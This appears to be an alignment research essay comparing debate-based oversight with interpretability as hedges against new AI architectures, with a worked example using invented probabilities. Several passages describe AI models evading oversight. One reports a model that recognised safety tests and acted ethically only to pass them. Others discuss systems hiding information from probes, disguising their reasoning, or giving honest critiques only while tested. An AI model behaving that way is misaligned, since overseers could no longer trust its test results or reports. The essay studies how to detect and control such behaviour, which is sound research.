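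## Oversight protocols and interpretability as hedges compared

If future AI has a new architecture, oversight protocols look like the safer hedge. Developers could run a protocol such as debate on any system that can argue in words, but researchers might have to rebuild their interpretability methods. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) raises this concern about interpretability and adds that nobody could monitor the written reasoning of a system that doesn't use natural language. In the worst case, alignment researchers might be "back at square one".

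This comparison is about whether developers could use a method on the new system at all. They also need to know whether it would work, which for debate depends on the system's capability profile.

### What might carry over from language models

Some alignment researchers expect much of today's research to stay useful even if the first dangerous AI is not a language model. They define language-model AI by its training, which starts with large amounts of data about the world, followed by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A Mamba model trained in the usual way fits this definition, although it isn't a transformer. Systems outside the definition might learn mainly by adding to a memory bank after training, or learn to pursue goals before they learn much about the world.

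These researchers expect *black-box evaluations*, which test a system only by its behaviour, to transfer without changes. For example, a test of whether a system can break into a computer network does not depend on how the system works inside.

They expect a good deal of interpretability to transfer as well. A general AI should need only a small part of its knowledge for any one task, so methods that look for a few active components should find something in most designs. Systems that learn about the same world may also form similar concepts, which could let researchers translate an unfamiliar system's activations into those of a language model they already understand. The evidence on Mamba and RWKV fits these expectations, but both are language models under this definition, so researchers can infer little from it about other kinds of systems.

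The same researchers worry that black-box tests might not work on a new kind of system. If the system generalises from its training in a different way, a questionnaire that detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about its behaviour.

Generalising interpretability findings is already a problem among language models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model holds for another.

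In the research proposal *MoSSAIC*, Farr is more worried about interpretability, and considers it unclear how well methods that explain a network through its causal mechanisms will generalise as AI becomes more capable and new architectures appear. The same program can run on very different machinery. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any program that an ordinary computer can. But knowing how a program works on the grid would hardly help an engineer fix it on a laptop.

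Farr's list of threats also includes changes to a model's *scaffolding*, the software that gives it tools and memory. Suppose a probe detects plans inside a network, and developers then turn it into an agent that keeps its plans in a file. The probe may find nothing, even though the network is the same. This change would affect debate less, because the whole agent can take part and the judge sees only its statements. But tools also change what the agent can do, so its capability profile may no longer be the one developers tested.

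### What advocates of each method expect

People who work on oversight protocols are less confident about them than the usual comparison suggests. Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he hopes for theories of alignment that don't depend on the details of the transformer. He compared this to physics, where one can model a steel beam without modelling its atoms. But he also said that no current method for having models supervise each other is certain to work at scale.

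One reason is that current models are poor at long debates. Irving says their accuracy declines after a couple of adversarial turns, whereas people can argue for hours, and he is sure a superintelligent system would not have this weakness. If he is right, today's experiments test debaters whose capabilities differ from those of the systems that matter most, whether or not those systems are transformers.

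Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, describes its research as a set of bets that could all fail. It says debate is useless if training can't reach its *equilibria*, the combinations of strategies in which no debater gains by changing strategy alone, even if those equilibria are safe in theory. Resolution does not discuss state-space models here, but architecture could directly affect whether training reaches the equilibria, because two networks with different designs might learn different strategies from the same rewards.

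Interpretability researchers have also lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why one of the company's teams gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks, a goal it now calls "one bet among several". The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as steering, probing and reading a model's reasoning.

This change may have unintentionally made interpretability a better hedge against new architectures, because probing and steering already work on some recurrent models.

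Other interpretability researchers are more ambitious. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, whom thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A preliminary audit of the transformer Qwen3-32B suggested roughly 90% of the units examined had one main function. Cammarata studied image models as well as language models and presents the finding as applying to neural networks in general. thezvi considers the work important but thinks some reactions to it were overblown.

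If the finding extends to state-space models, researchers could study a new network neuron by neuron. They might be able to keep their methods, but they would still have to identify what each neuron does, because individual neurons barely matched between Pythia and Mamba.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) states a central principle of its work on model internals in terms that apply to any architecture. It hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model, estimate how often they would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan depends on several parts that may not work, but it shows that research on internals does not have to be about transformers.

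### What each method needs

A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and infers that the learner will also drive safely at night. This is reasonable because people who can merge and park by day can usually drive in the dark. A driverless car could take the same test, but passing would be weaker evidence that it drives safely at night, because it might have a camera problem that no human driver has.

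Similarly, developers could already have two state-space models debate before a judge, but the verdicts would be useful only if the debaters and the judge had the right skills. In online comments about the theory of debate, Irving explains that the second debater also has to know what the first one knows. If the first is a much stronger or very different model, it can steer the argument to topics where the second can't defend itself. Using the same model for both roles and letting the second see the first's thoughts or context should help.

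The table lists the main conditions for several methods. In the last column, the judge can be a person or a model. For interpretability, the judge is whoever interprets the results.

| Method | Needs from the architecture | Needs from the overseen system's profile | Needs from the judge's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate about an answer | Enough memory to follow the transcript | Finds errors that the judge would miss; argues better for the truth; knows what its opponent knows | Decides narrow disputes correctly; has calibrated confidence; responds to content |
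| Training through debate | Training can reach good strategies | Explores enough strategies; does not learn tricks faster than skills | Has few errors that the system can find and exploit |
| Probes and steering | Activations that researchers can read and change; concepts stored in a form the method can detect | Has computed the relevant information; has not learned to hide it | Can label examples of what to look for |
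| Circuit tracing | Known components and tools that fit them | Uses mechanisms simple enough to follow | Can tell a correct explanation from a plausible one |
| Reading written reasoning | Long calculations have to pass through text | Needs to write its steps down; does not disguise them | Recognises bad reasoning |

The conditions for debate come mostly from the experiments and theorems, and the need for exploration comes from *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The conditions a judge must meet for interpretability are mostly inferences. A person or model has to decide whether a feature represents deception, and one that accepts plausible stories too easily will make mistakes in this task as well as in debates.

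Every method depends to some extent on both the architecture and the capability profile. Debate depends little on the architecture but heavily on the two capability profiles, while circuit tracing is the most dependent on the architecture. Probes and steering fall in between, so "interpretability" is too broad a category for a funder who is worried about new architectures.

### A comparison with invented numbers

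Suppose a funder has to choose between debate and interpretability, and there is a 50% chance that the first dangerous AI will have a new architecture. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Debate works with probability 0.6 if the capability profile it relies on holds, and with probability 0.2 if that profile breaks. Interpretability works with probability 0.5 if the architecture stays the same and 0.25 if it changes. If the profile breaks with probability $q$, debate's chance of working is

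$$0.6(1-q) + 0.2q = 0.6 - 0.4q.$$

In the stable case, $q$ is 0.1 whether or not the architecture changes. In the unstable case, it is 0.6 if the architecture stays the same and 0.8 if it changes.

| | Same architecture | New architecture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Debate, stable profile | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Debate, unstable profile | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
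| At least one works, stable profile | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.725 |
| At least one works, unstable profile | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Debate is clearly the better choice if the capability profile is stable, but interpretability is better overall if it is unstable. With these numbers, debate is the better choice as long as the average chance of a break is below about 56%.

The middle column is the relevant one for a funder who wants a hedge specifically against a new architecture, and debate leads there in both cases. In the unstable case it leads by only 3 points, and interpretability is ahead overall because it does much better if the architecture stays the same. For interpretability to lead in the middle column too, the profile would have to break more than 87.5% of the time after a change of architecture.

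Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, debate made no detectable difference in two of five pairings, which suggests that an unfavourable profile is a real possibility. But the researchers did not choose the pairings as a sample of future systems, so the result does not imply a 40% chance of failure.

### The value of funding both

The last two rows of the table assume that, within each column, the two methods fail independently. If the architecture stays the same and the profile is unstable, for example, the chance that at least one works is

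$$1 - (1-0.36)(1-0.5) = 0.68.$$

Averaged over both columns, adding interpretability to debate raises the chance of success from 0.56 to 0.725 in the stable case and from 0.32 to 0.57 in the unstable case. A second method helps more when debate is less reliable.

Assuming the two methods fail independently is generous, because a system that is very good at deception might defeat both. If the methods failed together as often as possible given these numbers, the chance that at least one works would be 0.56 in the stable case and 0.39 in the unstable case. Adding the weaker method to the better one would provide no benefit in the stable case and less than 2 percentage points in the unstable case.

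OpenAI gave a related reason for granting about £5.6 million to outside alignment research. It wants others to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" because nobody knows yet which approaches will last as AI becomes more capable. Irving also told 80,000 Hours that spending on any one area has diminishing returns. The last million spent on the area that looks most promising may achieve less than the first million spent on another.

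If only one method works, developers also need to know which one. Suppose the judge in a debate approves a plan, but a probe indicates that the system that proposed it is lying. Either method could have failed. Rejecting every plan that either method flags would be safer, but it would also reject good plans whenever one method raised a false alarm.

### Keeping the same judge

A defender of debate could reply that the table exaggerates how much can go wrong. Developers choose the judge, so they could keep a well-tested transformer in that role even if the system it oversees has a new architecture. The conditions in the last column would then seem safe.

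Keeping the same judge preserves its skills, but researchers measured those skills on the arguments and mistakes of older systems. A new system might make errors the judge has never had to catch.

A debater can also learn bad habits from a fixed judge, just as a Go program can from an opponent of fixed strength. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a program trained to beat such an opponent soon becomes a bad player, because it learns moves that work only on that opponent. He has noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weak players.

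Developers should be more reluctant to keep the old model as the opponent. Having a trusted transformer argue against an unfamiliar state-space model creates the kind of mismatch that Irving warns about. Two copies of the new model would be better matched, though they might share the same blind spots.

### Measuring the profile before deployment

Once the new system exists, developers can test whether its capability profile has changed. They could compare the critic with the judge on problems with known answers, as Elasky and colleagues propose, and rely on debate only if the critic has a usable advantage.

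In the invented example, suppose developers have prepared both methods and can find out for certain whether the profile has held. They use debate if it has and interpretability if it hasn't. In the unstable case, this gives them a 0.43 chance of success, compared with 0.375 if they always use interpretability. In the stable case, their chance rises only from 0.56 to about 0.58, because the profile rarely breaks. Measuring the profile is therefore more valuable in the unstable case, where funders have less reason to trust debate in advance, but it helps only if developers have another method to switch to.

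A real measurement could also be misleading. Google DeepMind reports that when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

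A new system might similarly give honest critiques during a test and dishonest ones afterwards. Black-box tests would run on it without changes, but their results would be wrong, and in Sonnet's case developers needed interpretability to discover how wrong. Oversight protocols may therefore depend on interpretability more than people usually assume when comparing the two.

The steering vector that worked best on Sonnet came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Researchers could try a method this simple on a new architecture within days. They would still have to check that the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested and did not simply make the model behave worse.

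### Using interpretability on the judge

If the judge remains a transformer, researchers can use their existing interpretability tools on it, even if the system it oversees has a different architecture. Developers could use a probe like the one that detected shuffled steps in Sun and colleagues' experiment to tell when a judge is about to approve an argument whose steps are out of order.

*Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* counts using interpretability to notice bad outputs as a form of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. On this view, the two hedges overlap, and some interpretability research is also oversight research.

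A modest improvement to the judge could change the comparison. If auditing the judge with interpretability tools raised debate's chance of working with a broken profile from 0.2 to 0.3, debate's overall chance in the unstable case would rise from 0.32 to 0.39, slightly above interpretability's 0.375. But the two methods would become less independent, because a flaw in the tools could now cause both to fail.

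### When architecture and profile change together

A new architecture and a broken profile are likely to coincide, although the example treats them as separate events. Companies adopt a new architecture because it does something better or more cheaply, so a state-space or diffusion system that developers have to oversee will probably have different strengths from the transformers it replaced. For instance, a more efficient way to handle long texts might let debaters argue at much greater length than any judge has been tested on.

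This is why, in the unstable case, the profile is more likely to break after a change of architecture. Even so, the change lowers debate's chance of working by only 8 percentage points, from 0.36 to 0.28, while it lowers interpretability's by 25. A broken profile lowers debate's chance by 40 points, and the profile could break even if the next model is a transformer.
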